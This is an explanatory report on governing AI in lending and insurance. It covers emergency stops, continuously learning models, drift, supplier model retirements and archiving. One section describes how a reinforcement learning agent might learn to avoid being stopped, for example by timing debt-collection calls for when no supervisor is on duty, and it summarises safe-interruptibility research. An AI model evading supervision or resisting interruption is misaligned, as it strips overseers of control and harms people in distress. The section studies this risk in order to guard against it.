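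The operator then revokes the agent's credentials, including any keys the agent has created or passed on. The insurer can make this easier by giving agents permissions that lapse every five minutes unless a separate control system renews them. To stop the whole family of agents, the operator ends the renewals, and all of them lose access within five minutes, even if the insurer has overlooked one. However, healthy agents also stop if the control system breaks down. This is usually acceptable for payments, but may not be for an agent that blocks stolen cards.

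When a firm shuts a system down, it should freeze the queues without deleting anything. If 40 claim payments are scheduled, deleting them would destroy evidence and leave customers with valid claims waiting for money that nobody knows is due. But if staff pay 25 of those claims by hand during the shutdown, restarting the queue would pay those customers again. Each task therefore needs a fresh check before release, and the system should discard tasks older than a day only after someone has handled the claim.

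Automatic retries are easy to overlook. Many systems retry failed payments, perhaps after ten minutes and then after an hour, so a payment blocked at noon could go through at one o'clock if someone lifts the block too early.

### A payment stopped after three of five steps

The agent pays a $4,000 claim in five steps. It approves the claim, reserves the money in the insurer's account, sends the transfer, marks the claim as paid and writes to the customer. The operator stops it after the third step. The money has gone, but the claim file still shows the claim as approved but unpaid. A clerk who takes over with only that file will probably pay the claim again.

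Staff first have to find out whether the payment was right. If it was, they should finish the job, and if it was wrong, they should undo it:

| Step | State at the stop | If the payment was right | If the payment was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the claim | Done | Leave it | Reopen the claim |
| Reserve $4,000 | Done | Set it against the transfer | Close it after the money returns or the insurer records a loss |
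| Send the transfer | Done | Leave it | Ask the bank to recall it and the recipient to repay |
| Mark the claim as paid | Not done | Do it by hand | Mark it "paid in error" at once |
| Write to the customer | Not done | Send the letter | Explain the mistake |

Reversing a completed step usually means taking a new action that offsets it. The insurer can't erase a transfer, but it can receive one in the other direction, and its records should show both. Staff should first mark the claim so that nobody pays it again, then try to recover the money, and then close the reservation. If they closed the $4,000 reservation first, the insurer's accounts would show money that it no longer has.

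A recall may fail because the recipient has already spent or moved the money. A kill switch can't prevent this, so the best protection comes before the third step. The insurer can require a second approval for large transfers, or hold all transfers for 15 minutes. At 40 payments an hour, a 15-minute hold would let the operator completely cancel about ten transfers.

The hardest cases are those where nobody knows whether the third step finished. The agent may have sent the instruction and stopped before the bank replied, so its log shows an attempt but no result. Staff should ask the bank, using the payment's unique reference, and should not send a new payment until they have the answer. If the bank rejects a second payment with the same reference, an accidental repeat does no harm.

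The insurer can also make the steps safer to interrupt by having the agent mark the claim "payment in progress" before it sends the transfer. If the agent is stopped at any later point, the clerk will see the warning in the file and know to check with the bank first.

Suppose the stop interrupts 50 claims: 20 before the transfer, 25 after it and five with an unknown result. The first 20 can go to staff as ordinary work once someone has cancelled their reservations. If each claim is $4,000, the other 30 could lead to up to $120,000 in double payments. One officer needs five hours to check them, at ten minutes each. Until those checks are done, the fallback should pay new claims only.

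## Keeping the controls effective when the system keeps learning

The lender tested its alarms, fallback and emergency stop on one version of the model. If the model changes every month, or after every loan, the results gradually stop applying to the system in use. How fast depends on what causes the changes and whether anyone can check each one before it takes effect.

### Kinds of updating

A fixed model keeps the same parameters until someone releases a new version, which is an ordinary revision. In periodic retraining, a form of continuous learning, the lender refits the model to newer data on a schedule, such as once a month. In another form, the software adjusts the parameters slightly after every observation, such as a customer repaying a loan or a payment turning out to be fraudulent. The supplier of a bought model decides when it changes, and the buyer may find out only from the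 model's answers.

| Kind of updating | What starts a change | What the lender can check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | A decision to revise it | The whole new version |
| Periodic retraining | A date in the calendar | Each new version, if the schedule leaves time |
| Learning after every observation | Each new outcome | The learning method and its limits, but not the resulting parameters |
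| Bought model | The supplier's decision | Whatever the supplier announces in time |

A machine learning model doesn't necessarily keep learning once it is in service. Google's *Applying model risk management guidance to artificial intelligence/machine learning-based risk models* (2023) calls such models "potentially dynamic" and adds that they often can't change without human involvement. The lender should therefore check whether each system on its list updates itself and, if so, who can see when it does.

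A system can also change while its parameters stay fixed. A language model may save notes on earlier cases and read them before the next one, so a wrong note affects later answers. Steptoe points out that giving an agent more authority or more customer data can change its risk even if the underlying model stays the same.

### What learning does to each control

Frequent retraining weakens validation first. If the lender retrains its system every 30 days and an independent validation takes six weeks, the validation report will describe a version that went out of use 12 days earlier. According to Steptoe, under the OCC's framework, validation at a single point in time may not be enough when updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications change a system's behaviour. Validators can respond by examining the updating process, meaning the data it uses, the limits on it and the tests each update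 has to pass.

The saved version also becomes outdated, even though the file doesn't change. If the lender saved a copy in January, added a loan product in March and changed the income field in May, the January model may not process July's applications correctly. Even if it does, its estimates reflect last year's customers.

Staff lose practice as the model takes over more of the work. Suppose a year of rarely deciding cases slows the lender's 20 officers from 25 cases a day each to 20. The fallback's queue would then grow by 400 a day instead of 300 and pass the limit of 1,500 during the fourth day.

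The model may also learn to fix an error that an overlay already corrects, so that the error is corrected twice, as happened with recalibration in the earlier example. Learning makes remediation harder too, because the lender has to know which version refused each applicant before it can say what a sound version would have done.

### Moving and fixed references

When an alarm compares each month with the previous one, its reference shifts along with the fault. Suppose the lender sorts applicants' scores into two bands, each with half of the applicants at launch, and the first band's share then grows by four percentage points every month. The table shows the population stability index, the measure of shifts described earlier, calculated against two references.

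| Month | Share in each band | Index against the previous month | Index against launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 / 46 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 58 / 42 | 0.006 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 62 / 38 | 0.007 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 66 / 34 | 0.007 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 70 / 30 | 0.007 | 0.169 |
| 6 | 74 / 26 | 0.008 | 0.251 |

The index stays below 0.01 when each month is compared with the one before, and banks customarily start to investigate at 0.1. It passes 0.1 in the fourth month and 0.25 in the sixth when the comparison is with the launch figures. Adding up the six monthly figures would also miss the change, because they total only 0.04. The index grows roughly with the square of the shift, so a shift six times as large gives an index about 36 times as high.

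The lender needs both references. Last week's figures are better for catching a sudden change, such as a data feed that switches format overnight, because they already reflect earlier changes. The launch figures catch slow movement, but they also go out of date when the business changes for legitimate reasons. If the lender starts lending to students, the index against launch may stay above 0.25 permanently, and staff will learn to ignore it. The lender should then set a new fixed reference, but only as part of a validated release, and it should keep the old one on file.

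A high index doesn't show whether the applicants or the model changed. Two further runs can separate the causes:

- **Stored applications through today's model:** if their scores differ from those at launch, the model has changed.
- **Today's applications through the launch model:** if their scores differ from those of the launch applicants, the applicants have changed.

The Reserve Bank of India's June draft calls for ongoing drift monitoring but doesn't specify a baseline. A firm could follow it by comparing each month only with the one before, and miss the entire shift shown in the table.

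### How a model's decisions return as data

A lender sees repayment only from the people it accepts, so a model that keeps learning corrects its underestimates of risk but not the overestimates that lead it to reject people. Suppose the lender rejects anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 8 percent. If the model puts one group's risk at 6 percent when it is actually 12, the group gets loans, the defaults arrive over the next year, and the estimate rises. If the model puts another group's risk at 9 percent when it is actually 5, nobody in that group gets a loan, so there are no repayments to correct the estimate.

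One remedy is to accept a few borderline applicants at random. The lender could approve ten a day whose estimated risk is just above the threshold and limit each loan to $1,000. Of the 300 loans made in 30 days, about 15 will default within a year if the true risk is 5 percent, and about 27 if it is 9 percent. That difference is usually large enough to tell the two rates apart. At 9 percent, the lender loses up to about $27,000 before interest. The test should stay near the threshold, because lending to people who are very unlikely to repay harms them as well as the lender.

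Overrides also become training data if the lender retrains the model on its officers' decisions. Suppose officers review the 60 wrong declines that the misread wages cause each day and catch 40 percent of them, reversing 24 and upholding 36. The training data then gains 36 records a day in which a person apparently agreed with a wrong decline. Correct overrides can also mislead the model. When an officer approves someone because of a signed job contract that the model can't see, the model may learn that everyone with the same recorded income is a good risk.

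Leaving these cases out isn't safe. *removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a mathematical example in which deleting every interrupted history distorts what the system learns. Lending produces the same distortion automatically, because a loan that an officer stops never generates a repayment record. Suppose 12 of 100 similar applicants would default, and officers stop ten of the loans, including six that would have gone bad. The other 90 loans produce six defaults, so the model learns a default risk of 6.7 percent and approves such applicants. This works while the officers keep checking, but if management sees the good figures and ends the review, 12 percent will default.

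The lender should store repayment outcomes separately from the officer's decisions, and train on those outcomes where they are available. It should also record which approvals passed a human check, so that developers know which loans turned out well partly because of that check.

### Whether a system can learn to avoid being stopped

A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Suppose a bank uses one to decide which debtors to phone and when, and rewards it for money recovered. Supervisors cut off calls to people in distress, which reduces the system's reward, so it might learn to place those calls when no supervisor is on duty.

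*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem using the example of a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, which leaves it with a reward of 0. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors even though its owner values the outdoor work more.

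Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's behaviour, so that it doesn't count as part of the task:

probability of an action = θ × I × (its probability under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (its probability under the agent's own policy)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. I is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on whether the situation calls for an interruption, and θ limits the probability that the interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such an agent does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

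Whether this works depends on how the agent values its next step. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, update their estimates towards different targets:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, the best next action is worth 10, and a supervisor forces one worth 2. The Q-learning target is 10 and the Sarsa target is 2.8. As a result, only Sarsa lowers its estimate of the action that led to the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain assumptions. Sarsa is not, but a simple modification makes it safely interruptible.

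An agent that plans around future interruptions is not always safe either. In one example, such an agent chooses an option with a reward of 0.9 per step because the option with a reward of 1 leads to a place where someone can interrupt it.

The proof for Q-learning assumes that the number of possible situations is finite, that the agent can get from any situation to any other, and that it never stops trying every action in every situation. The rewards must be bounded, and the learning steps must shrink at a suitable rate. The paper also assumes that the designers chose the right reward.

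The assumption about θ matters most to a firm. For the agent to explore enough, θ has to stay below 1 and approach it only over time. One schedule in the paper is θ = 1 − c / log(t), where t counts the steps and c is a constant between 0 and 1. When c is 1, θ is about 0.93 after a million steps, so the agent could ignore about 7 percent of stop commands. A smaller c reduces that figure but slows exploration. A bank should not accept a kill switch that sometimes fails. It can enforce every stop from outside the agent. The agent may then never learn the best behaviour in situations where people always stop it, but this loss is usually small.

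Interrupting one of several learning agents also changes what the others observe. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions that make interruptions safe when each agent takes the others' actions into account as it learns. These conditions are not enough for agents that learn independently, which must also detect interruptions and remove the affected observations. A firm with several learning agents should therefore mark each interruption in every agent's data.

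These results apply most directly to systems that learn a sequence of actions, such as when to phone debtors or how to split up a large securities order. Most models used in business are outside their scope. A credit model, for example, predicts defaults and gets no reward for staying in service, so its training does not encourage it to avoid being stopped. Overrides can bias its data, as described above, but that is a different problem.

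Agents built on language models don't meet the assumptions. They rarely see exactly the same situation twice, and much of their training took place at the supplier. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealised agent, one too powerful for any computer to run, can be safely interruptible. This refutes the claim that every highly capable agent must resist shutdown, but it doesn't show that a particular product is safely interruptible. A bank can at least check whether its agent's behaviour changes after interruptions, for example whether more of its calls fall outside supervised hours.

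### Limits, snapshots and a separate switch for learning

A firm should first decide which parts of the system may update automatically. In paragraph 56 of its June draft, the Reserve Bank of India asks for a clear scope, a strict justification for enabling automatic updates, better checks on data quality, and stricter and more frequent monitoring. The lender might let the model adjust its average estimate by up to 0.3 percentage points a month, but by no more than one point in total since the last validation. Without the total limit, the estimate could move by 3.6 points in a year without breaching the monthly limit. Automatic updates should not add inputs, change the decision threshold or extend the model to new groups of customers.

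New data should wait before the model learns from it. If a firm holds records for a week, any fault that staff find in that time never reaches the model's parameters. The delay also helps against manipulation. A criminal could send hundreds of small, harmless transfers to a new account until a fraud model treats such transfers as normal, and then send a large one. Limiting how much any one customer or account can influence an update makes this harder.

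Each version needs a snapshot of the model and the data behind it. The Central Bank of the UAE asks institutions to record, for each version of an important model, the new data used, changes to the algorithm and the documentation, changes in how the model uses its variables, and the expected outcome. The expected outcome is easy to skip, but if developers write down that an update should raise approvals by about one point and approvals rise by six, they know at once that something is wrong. A model that learns after every observation produces too many versions to save, so the lender can take a snapshot each night and log the updates in between. The lender should also record the number of the version that made each decision.

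The lender also needs a test set that never enters the learning loop, such as 1,000 past applications with results that staff have verified. It should include verified declines, because otherwise the test will miss the same cases as the training data. Test results become less reliable when developers use the same set too often. If the team compares 50 versions that each have a true accuracy of 90 percent and make independent errors, the best one will score about 92 percent by luck alone. Someone outside the team should therefore run the test and report only pass or fail. Each year the lender can add recent cases while keeping the old ones separate.

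A freeze switch fixes the model's parameters so that it stops learning but continues to decide cases, unlike the kill switch, which stops the decisions. New data stays in the holding area until someone has checked it. Freezing does not interrupt service to customers, so the operator should be free to do it as soon as they suspect a problem, without meeting the written conditions for a full stop. The lender should test the switch by freezing the model, sending it new outcomes, and checking that its answers to the stored applications stay the same.

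Finally, the lender should regularly run the last validated version of the system. It can do this once a month on a day's live applications, without sending out the answers. This shows whether the old version still runs and whether its estimates are still usable. It also shows whether the updates have improved the system. If six months of updates have not, the lender is taking the risks of learning without any benefit. On the same day, officers can stay in practice by deciding a batch of stored applications themselves.

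### When freezing is the wrong response

Freezing a model preserves what it has already learned. If faulty data has been updating the model's parameters for ten days, a freeze prevents further damage, but the existing damage continues to affect its decisions. The lender then has to roll back to a snapshot from before the fault, or suspend the model if no usable snapshot exists.

Freezing the model also doesn't help when the fault has nothing to do with learning. Misread wages cause 60 wrong declines a day whether or not the model updates itself. An operator who freezes the model may feel that the problem is under control and delay the step that would protect applicants.

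Freezing a fraud detection model can itself cause harm. Suppose a bank's model catches 180 of 200 attempted frauds a day, and criminals change their methods so quickly that a frozen model catches four fewer each day. On the tenth day it misses 60 attempts instead of 20, and over the ten days it misses 220 more than a model that still caught 180 a day. A freeze on such a system should lapse after a day or two unless someone renews it, and staff should meanwhile write temporary rules against the new methods.

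### Changes the supplier makes

When the lender buys a model, it usually can't stop the provider from updating it. The Reserve Bank of India's draft tells firms to consider the risk that a provider's updates change a model's behaviour or capabilities. Contracts can require the provider to give notice of updates, but the lender should also be able to detect changes itself.

A simple method is to send the same 200 stored cases to the bought model every night and count how many answers differ from the approved ones. If about 1 percent of a language model's answers differ even without an update, the lender should expect about two differences a night. An alarm set at eight differences would go off by chance only about once in two and a half years, and an update that changes 6 percent of the answers would set it off on the first night about nine times in ten. The stored cases should include awkward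 ones, such as weekly payslips, because updates often don't change the answers to easy cases. Kumari lists output stability among the checks that India's final guidance accepts when a bank cannot inspect a supplier's model.

When the alarm goes off, a bank that buys its system has fewer options than a firm with its own snapshots. It can ask the supplier for the previous version, limit how it uses the system's answers, or switch to the fallback. If the supplier's system also learns from the bank's data, the bank should find out whether its corrections affect other customers' models and whether their corrections affect its own.

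### Approving changes in advance

A regulator that approves a learning system only once faces the same difficulty as a validator. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026) warns that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed. Approving every update separately would be slow, so the FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes within it need no new submission.

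*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (2026), a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, sets out the three parts of a plan. The manufacturer describes the permitted modifications, specifies a protocol with acceptance criteria for testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

Fibresolve, a system for diagnosing the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how this works. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) describes an update made under the plan that the FDA had authorised along with the original device. The developers used each patient's data at only one stage, so the final test included nobody whose scans had helped to train the model. The updated device had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of other patients it correctly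 clears). It also had to perform no worse than the previous version, within a set margin, in subgroups of patients.

Comparing each version with both the previous one and the original targets is wise for the same reason that the lender needs two references. If each version only had to come within two points of the one before, the system's score could fall by almost 20 points over ten updates, which the original targets prevent.

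Fibresolve is a locked device, so its parameters stay fixed between updates and it does not adjust itself from patient to patient. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025) presents change control plans as a way to take advantage of continuous learning systems, but the Fibresolve plan governed a tested release. The example is therefore more relevant to a bank that retrains its model periodically than to one whose model learns after every observation.

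Most AI devices still have no such plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) counted plans in 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 percent. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA published its final guidance on the plans only in 2024, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, so the share may have risen since. The count doesn't cover how many manufacturers used their plans or whether patients benefited.

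Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act similarly makes an exception for planned changes to learning systems, but requires the provider to include those changes in the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The article sets no numerical limit and does not require a freeze switch. A recital reproduced by AI Act Explorer describes monitoring after launch as key to dealing promptly with the risks of systems that continue to learn.

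| | RBI draft, paragraph 56 | EU AI Act, Articles 15(4) and 43(4) | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm defines in advance | What may update automatically, and why | Changes to the system and its performance | Modifications, tests and acceptance criteria |
| Who checks the definition | The firm's own validators and approvers | For credit scoring, the provider itself | The FDA |
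| A change outside it | New validation and approval, if material | New conformity assessment, if substantial | Usually a new submission, if significant |
| Feedback loops | No specific rule | Explicit duty to reduce and address them | Depends on the plan |
| Force | Guidance | Binding from December 2027 for credit scoring | Binding conditions of the device's authorisation |

The main difference is who judges the plan. An FDA reviewer can reject a vague description of future changes, while a bank that builds its own credit model assesses itself under the EU Act. India's final guidance gives firms even more freedom. Mint reports that the guidance sets no timetable, prescribes no uniform validation standards and, in exceptional circumstances, lets firms use a model before validating it. A bank that relied on this exception for each monthly update would have no effective validation.

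A bank is free to write a stricter plan of its own. The lender's plan could permit a monthly refit with the same inputs and require every new version to pass the locked test set. Updates that together exceed the lender's existing limits for a material change would go through ordinary approval.

### Learning after every observation or frequent releases

The clear advantage of learning after every observation is speed. Google argues for using such models to detect fraud and money laundering, where criminals change their behaviour to avoid fixed rules. Because the models can change, Google wants regulators to rely mainly on extensive, ongoing testing of outcomes, and to encourage gradual rollouts and circuit breakers. Google sells AI to banks, so it benefits if supervisors accept these models. Its paper also excludes consumer lending, where its argument is much weaker.

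Suppose the lender releases a new version every 30 days, after a week of validation. The newest data in the live model is then between 7 and 37 days old, or 22 on average. Learning after every observation would remove that delay, but defaults take about a year to appear, so even a model that updates instantly relies on loans made a year ago. Instant updates would therefore reduce the total lag from about 387 days to 365, or by about 6 percent, and the lender could no longer test each version before using it to decide on loans. For credit, monthly or even quarterly validated releases are clearly better.

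The balance is different where outcomes arrive quickly. A bank may confirm a card fraud within two days, and a further 22-day delay could leave it defending against last month's methods. The bank can still avoid letting the live model change itself by training a new version every night, running it automatically through the locked test set, and releasing it in the morning to a tenth of transactions. If the new version fails, yesterday's stays in service. The bank loses a day of learning but can test every version before use.

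Learning within the day is justified only if a delay of hours does serious harm, the outcomes are reliable, and the bank can quickly undo a bad update. Even then, the bank can limit this learning to a narrow part of the system, such as the weight given to a newly reported fraudulent account, while the rest of the model changes only through tested releases.

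## Retiring an application for good

Even a credit model that the lender updates every month eventually goes out of use. In a planned retirement, or decommissioning, the lender finds the systems that depend on the model first and disconnects it near the end, whereas in an emergency stop the operator disconnects the system before finding out what depended on it. The lender can't count on switching the old model back on if it has overlooked something, because the staff and contracts behind the model will be gone.

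### The steps in order

| Step | What the lender does | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Records the reason, the date and the approver | The record states whether the model has a known fault |
| Find users | Lists every person and program that still calls the model | Each caller has an owner and a plan |
| Run the replacement alongside | Compares both models' answers on live applications | Staff can explain the differences |
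| Inform | Tells customers, staff and brokers what changes for them | The call centre can answer questions about old decisions |
| Move open cases | Assigns each unfinished case to the new process | No case is waiting for the old model |
| Withdraw access | Revokes credentials, stops scheduled jobs and data feeds | A test request fails |
| Archive | Saves what it must keep and deletes the rest | Someone has reproduced old decisions from the archive |
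| Check again | Looks for new calls to the old address | A full business year has passed without one |

From the recorded reason, staff can later see whether the lender still has remediation to do.

To find the remaining users, the lender can start with its inventory, which under the Reserve Bank of India's June draft should list each model's dependencies on other models. It should check the inventory against thirteen months of access logs, which would include both quarterly and yearly calls. If the program that forecasts loan losses calls the credit model once a quarter, a 30-day log has about a one in three chance of including that call, and for a yearly job the chance is about 8 percent. A lender without such logs can switch the model off for an hour on a quiet morning, and later for a whole day, to see what breaks. It should also check the dependent systems' results, because the forecasting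 program may keep using old scores without raising an error when it gets no new ones.

The replacement goes through the same staged release as a revised model. If the two models disagree on 5 percent of applications, the outcome for 100 applicants a day depends on which model the lender uses. The lender should settle in advance which model's result counts at each stage. If officers can see both results and choose, they may pick the one that helps them meet the month's lending target.

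Open cases take more work than they seem to. If the lender approves 1,200 applicants a day and its offers are valid for 30 days, up to 36,000 people may hold an offer from the old model when the lender retires it. The lender should honour those offers without rescoring the applicants. Applications still waiting for documents can go to the new model, with staff reviewing any that the old model provisionally approved and the new one declines.

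Data feeds are easy to forget when a lender withdraws access. A feed that still delivers applicants' bank data to a retired model costs money and gives the lender personal data it no longer has a reason to collect.

### How a retired component comes back

At Knight Capital, a reused flag reactivated code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. Restoring a backup can also reactivate a retired application. If the lender's servers fail a year after the credit model is retired and staff restore them from an old copy, the model returns with its scheduled jobs and may start sending letters.

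The lender can prevent this by deleting the code from live servers instead of just disabling it, and by never reusing the names of old flags. It should also revoke the model's credentials in the systems that receive its output, so that they reject anything a restored copy sends. After every restoration, someone should confirm that each system on the list of retired systems is still off.

A retired application's old address should stay in place for a while, refuse every request and record who sent it. The AI developer Anthropic offers something similar. According to its customer page *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail, and customers can export a record of their usage by access key and model. A bank that checks this record before the retirement date can find forgotten programs that still use the model before they fail.

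### What to keep and what to delete

The rules on retention count from different events:

| Rule | What it covers | Minimum or limit | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank of India, June draft | Inventory entry and documentation | At least ten years | Decommissioning, or the end of use as a backup or benchmark if later |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | The provider's technical documentation | Ten years | The system's launch |
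| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | Presumably the creation of each log |
| GDPR, Article 5 | Personal data | No longer than the purpose requires | No fixed date |

The two ten-year periods can end far apart. If a model launches in January 2028 and retires in January 2040, the AI Act's documentation period ends in January 2038, while the model is still in use. Under the Indian draft, the period would last until at least January 2050. The Indian rule is better suited to questions about old decisions, because a model can keep making decisions until it retires. In the EU, a substantial modification may shorten the gap, since the modified system counts as new. Banks and insurers in the EU must also keep the documentation and logs as part of their records under financial law, which may require longer periods.

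Six months of logs would be far too little for remediation. Wells Fargo's 2018 count of wrong mortgage refusals went back to 2010. But the GDPR does not let a firm keep everybody's data indefinitely in case it finds an error. The firm needs a purpose for each kind of record and a retention period that fits that purpose, such as the time in which customers can bring a claim. If a customer asks for erasure, the firm can still keep data that it has a legal duty to keep or needs to defend a claim.

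The lender can reconcile these demands by separating the records:

- **For at least ten years after retirement:** the documentation, validation reports, change log and saved versions of the model.
- **Until claims expire:** each applicant's inputs, the answer, the reasons and the version that decided.
- **No longer than the retirement itself:** spare test copies, and applicants' data that developers exported to their own computers.

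The saved versions usually contain little personal data, although a language model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. If a dispute or investigation is under way, the lender should suspend deletion of anything relevant to it.

### Reproducing a decision after the model has gone

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant in March 2026, retires the model in 2027 and receives a complaint from her lawyer in 2029. The lawyer wants to know why the lender refused her and whether it would have approved her with the correct income. The lender can explain the refusal from the stored inputs, answer and reasons, but it has to run the old model again to find out whether the correct income would have changed the result.

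The Indian draft requires an inventory entry and documentation but no working copy, so a firm could follow it for ten years and still be unable to answer the lawyer. The lender needs everything a rollback copy contains, along with any overlay that applied that day. It also needs the applicant's data as it first received them. If it kept only her name and asked the credit bureau again in 2029, it would get her score as of 2029.

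Storing the archive costs little, since at 50 kilobytes per application, 2,000 applications a day come to about 37 gigabytes a year, and ten years fit on an ordinary hard disk. The risk is that nobody will be able to run the files because the software they need no longer works on current computers. Before the lender deletes the live system, someone outside the development team should therefore reproduce 300 random decisions from the archive on a computer with no connection to other systems. If all 300 match, the share of decisions that the archive gets wrong is probably below 1 percent. Repeating the test every year would show when the archive needs newer software. Keeping the archive disconnected prevents the model from returning to service by accident.

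A lender that buys a language model from a vendor has no copy to archive. Anthropic has committed to preserving the parameters of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but this does not give customers access to them. OpenAI may, in some cases, sell continued access to a model after shutting it down. In October 2026, a user on OpenAI's Developer Community forum was looking for archived outputs of a retired version of GPT-3.5, probably the only remaining way to study its behaviour.

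Even a model that is still available may not give the same answer again. Developers have often used a setting called temperature to make a language model's answers less variable. Anthropic removed this setting and two related ones from the October 2026 version of its programming interface.

The lender should therefore store the complete instructions, the documents and the answer each time it uses the language model. Since it uses the model only to read payslips, it could then check the recorded income against the payslip and reproduce the decision from that income without the supplier's model.

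### When the supplier ends the model

A contract may guarantee continuity, but many customers depend on the supplier's general policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft publish such policies on pages for customers. *Gemini deprecations* sets out Google's policy, and Google Cloud publishes a separate one for its business platform. The periods below come from versions of these pages published between March and December 2026.

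| Provider | Notice before a generally available model ends | Previews and other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months; three for specialised variants | About two weeks may be enough for previews; safety or compliance can shorten any period |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Some cloud platforms set their own dates |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days; the end date is normally 18 months after launch | At least 30 days for previews; no extensions; emergency retirement possible |
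| Google, Gemini interface | "Advance notice", with no minimum | Listed dates are the earliest possible |
| Google Cloud | End date typically published at release, often a year ahead | New access ends one month before |

Databricks, which hosts other companies' models, gives 30 or 90 days.

Actual notice can be shorter than the general rule suggests. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down 92 days later, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gives no safety or compliance reason for these models on its page, and a user on its forum objects to a shutdown "without required notice".

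Different sellers can also retire the same model on different dates. Microsoft's June 2026 schedule set GPT-4.1's retirement for 14 October, three months before OpenAI's date. Customers who had trained the model further on their own data could keep using that version at Microsoft until October 2027, whereas at OpenAI such versions end with the underlying model. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that two of Google's own pages conflicted on when one model would be retired. A bank has to follow the dates set by the company that runs its service, and ask if they are unclear.

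The lender might reasonably allow 12 weeks, or 84 days, to move its payslip reader to a successor: one week to find every use, two to adapt the prompts and filters, one to run stored payslips, six for independent validation and two for a staged release. If it starts as soon as it receives notice, it will need its fallback for 24 days with 60 days' notice, but will have eight days to spare with 92.

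To compare the models, the lender could run 2,000 stored payslips through both. If the models disagree on 100, officers can check those in a little over eight hours, at five minutes each. The officers should also check a sample of the payslips on which the models agree. news.baeke.info (2026), a technology blog that summarises Microsoft's migration advice, warns that a successor can change the format of its answers or leave out fields while error rates stay the same. If the new model left out how often the applicant gets paid, the lender's old fault could return.

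The recommended successor may change too. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Deprecations* named GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, which was due to shut down on 11 December. By November OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A bank that had already validated GPT-5.6 Sol could reasonably stay with it, since OpenAI had announced no end date for it, but would probably have to migrate again sooner than if it chose GPT-6.1 Sol. Microsoft names a replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because an earlier choice might be outdated by the time customers need it.

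Microsoft also upgrades standard deployments automatically when a model retires. If the customer has turned off automatic upgrades, the service stops instead. A lender should turn them off for any system that affects loans. A stopped service is disruptive, but staff will notice and the fallback can take over. An automatic upgrade lets a new model read payslips before anyone has validated or approved it. For a tool that drafts internal summaries, the upgrade is probably the better choice. Google Cloud offers model names that always point to the newest stable version, and a bank should avoid them because they can also bring in an unvalidated model.

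The lender can avoid the rush by testing each new model when it appears, well before the supplier gives notice that it will withdraw the old one. It has to repeat this work for every new model, though. If each model lasts 18 months and validation takes 12 weeks, the lender will be validating the next one for 12 of every 78 weeks. If the lender runs a model on its own computers, under a licence that the supplier can't revoke, it can archive the model and use it for as long as it wants, but it also has to maintain and secure it.

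### When an authority orders deletion

A firm may also have to destroy a model because of how its training data was obtained. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has imposed this remedy, often called algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC has no such authority over banks, but it covers non-bank lenders and many companies that sell models to banks.

Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a machine learning model is a product of its data, so a company that deletes only the data keeps the benefit of having collected them. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the first use of algorithm deletion as a remedy to the 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had taken data from Facebook users. That order covered algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the data.

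The January 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, shows what such a deletion involves. The FTC alleged that the company had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition without proper consent, and had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with facial data it had derived without consent. It also had to delete any models or algorithms it had developed wholly or partly with the data, which the order called "Affected Work Product". Mintz reports that the company had 90 days to delete or destroy them.

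The words "in part" make the remedy severe. If 1 percent of a credit model's training records came from an unlawful source, the firm would have to destroy the whole model, because there is no simple way to remove those records' influence from its parameters. The firm would also have to find every later model trained from it and every saved copy, including the archive, which is possible only if it has recorded which data went into which version. Since redeveloping a credit model takes months, the firm would probably depend on its fallback after day 90. Before destroying the archive, it should ask the authority whether it may keep the records of individual decisions, which customers may need to contest a refusal.

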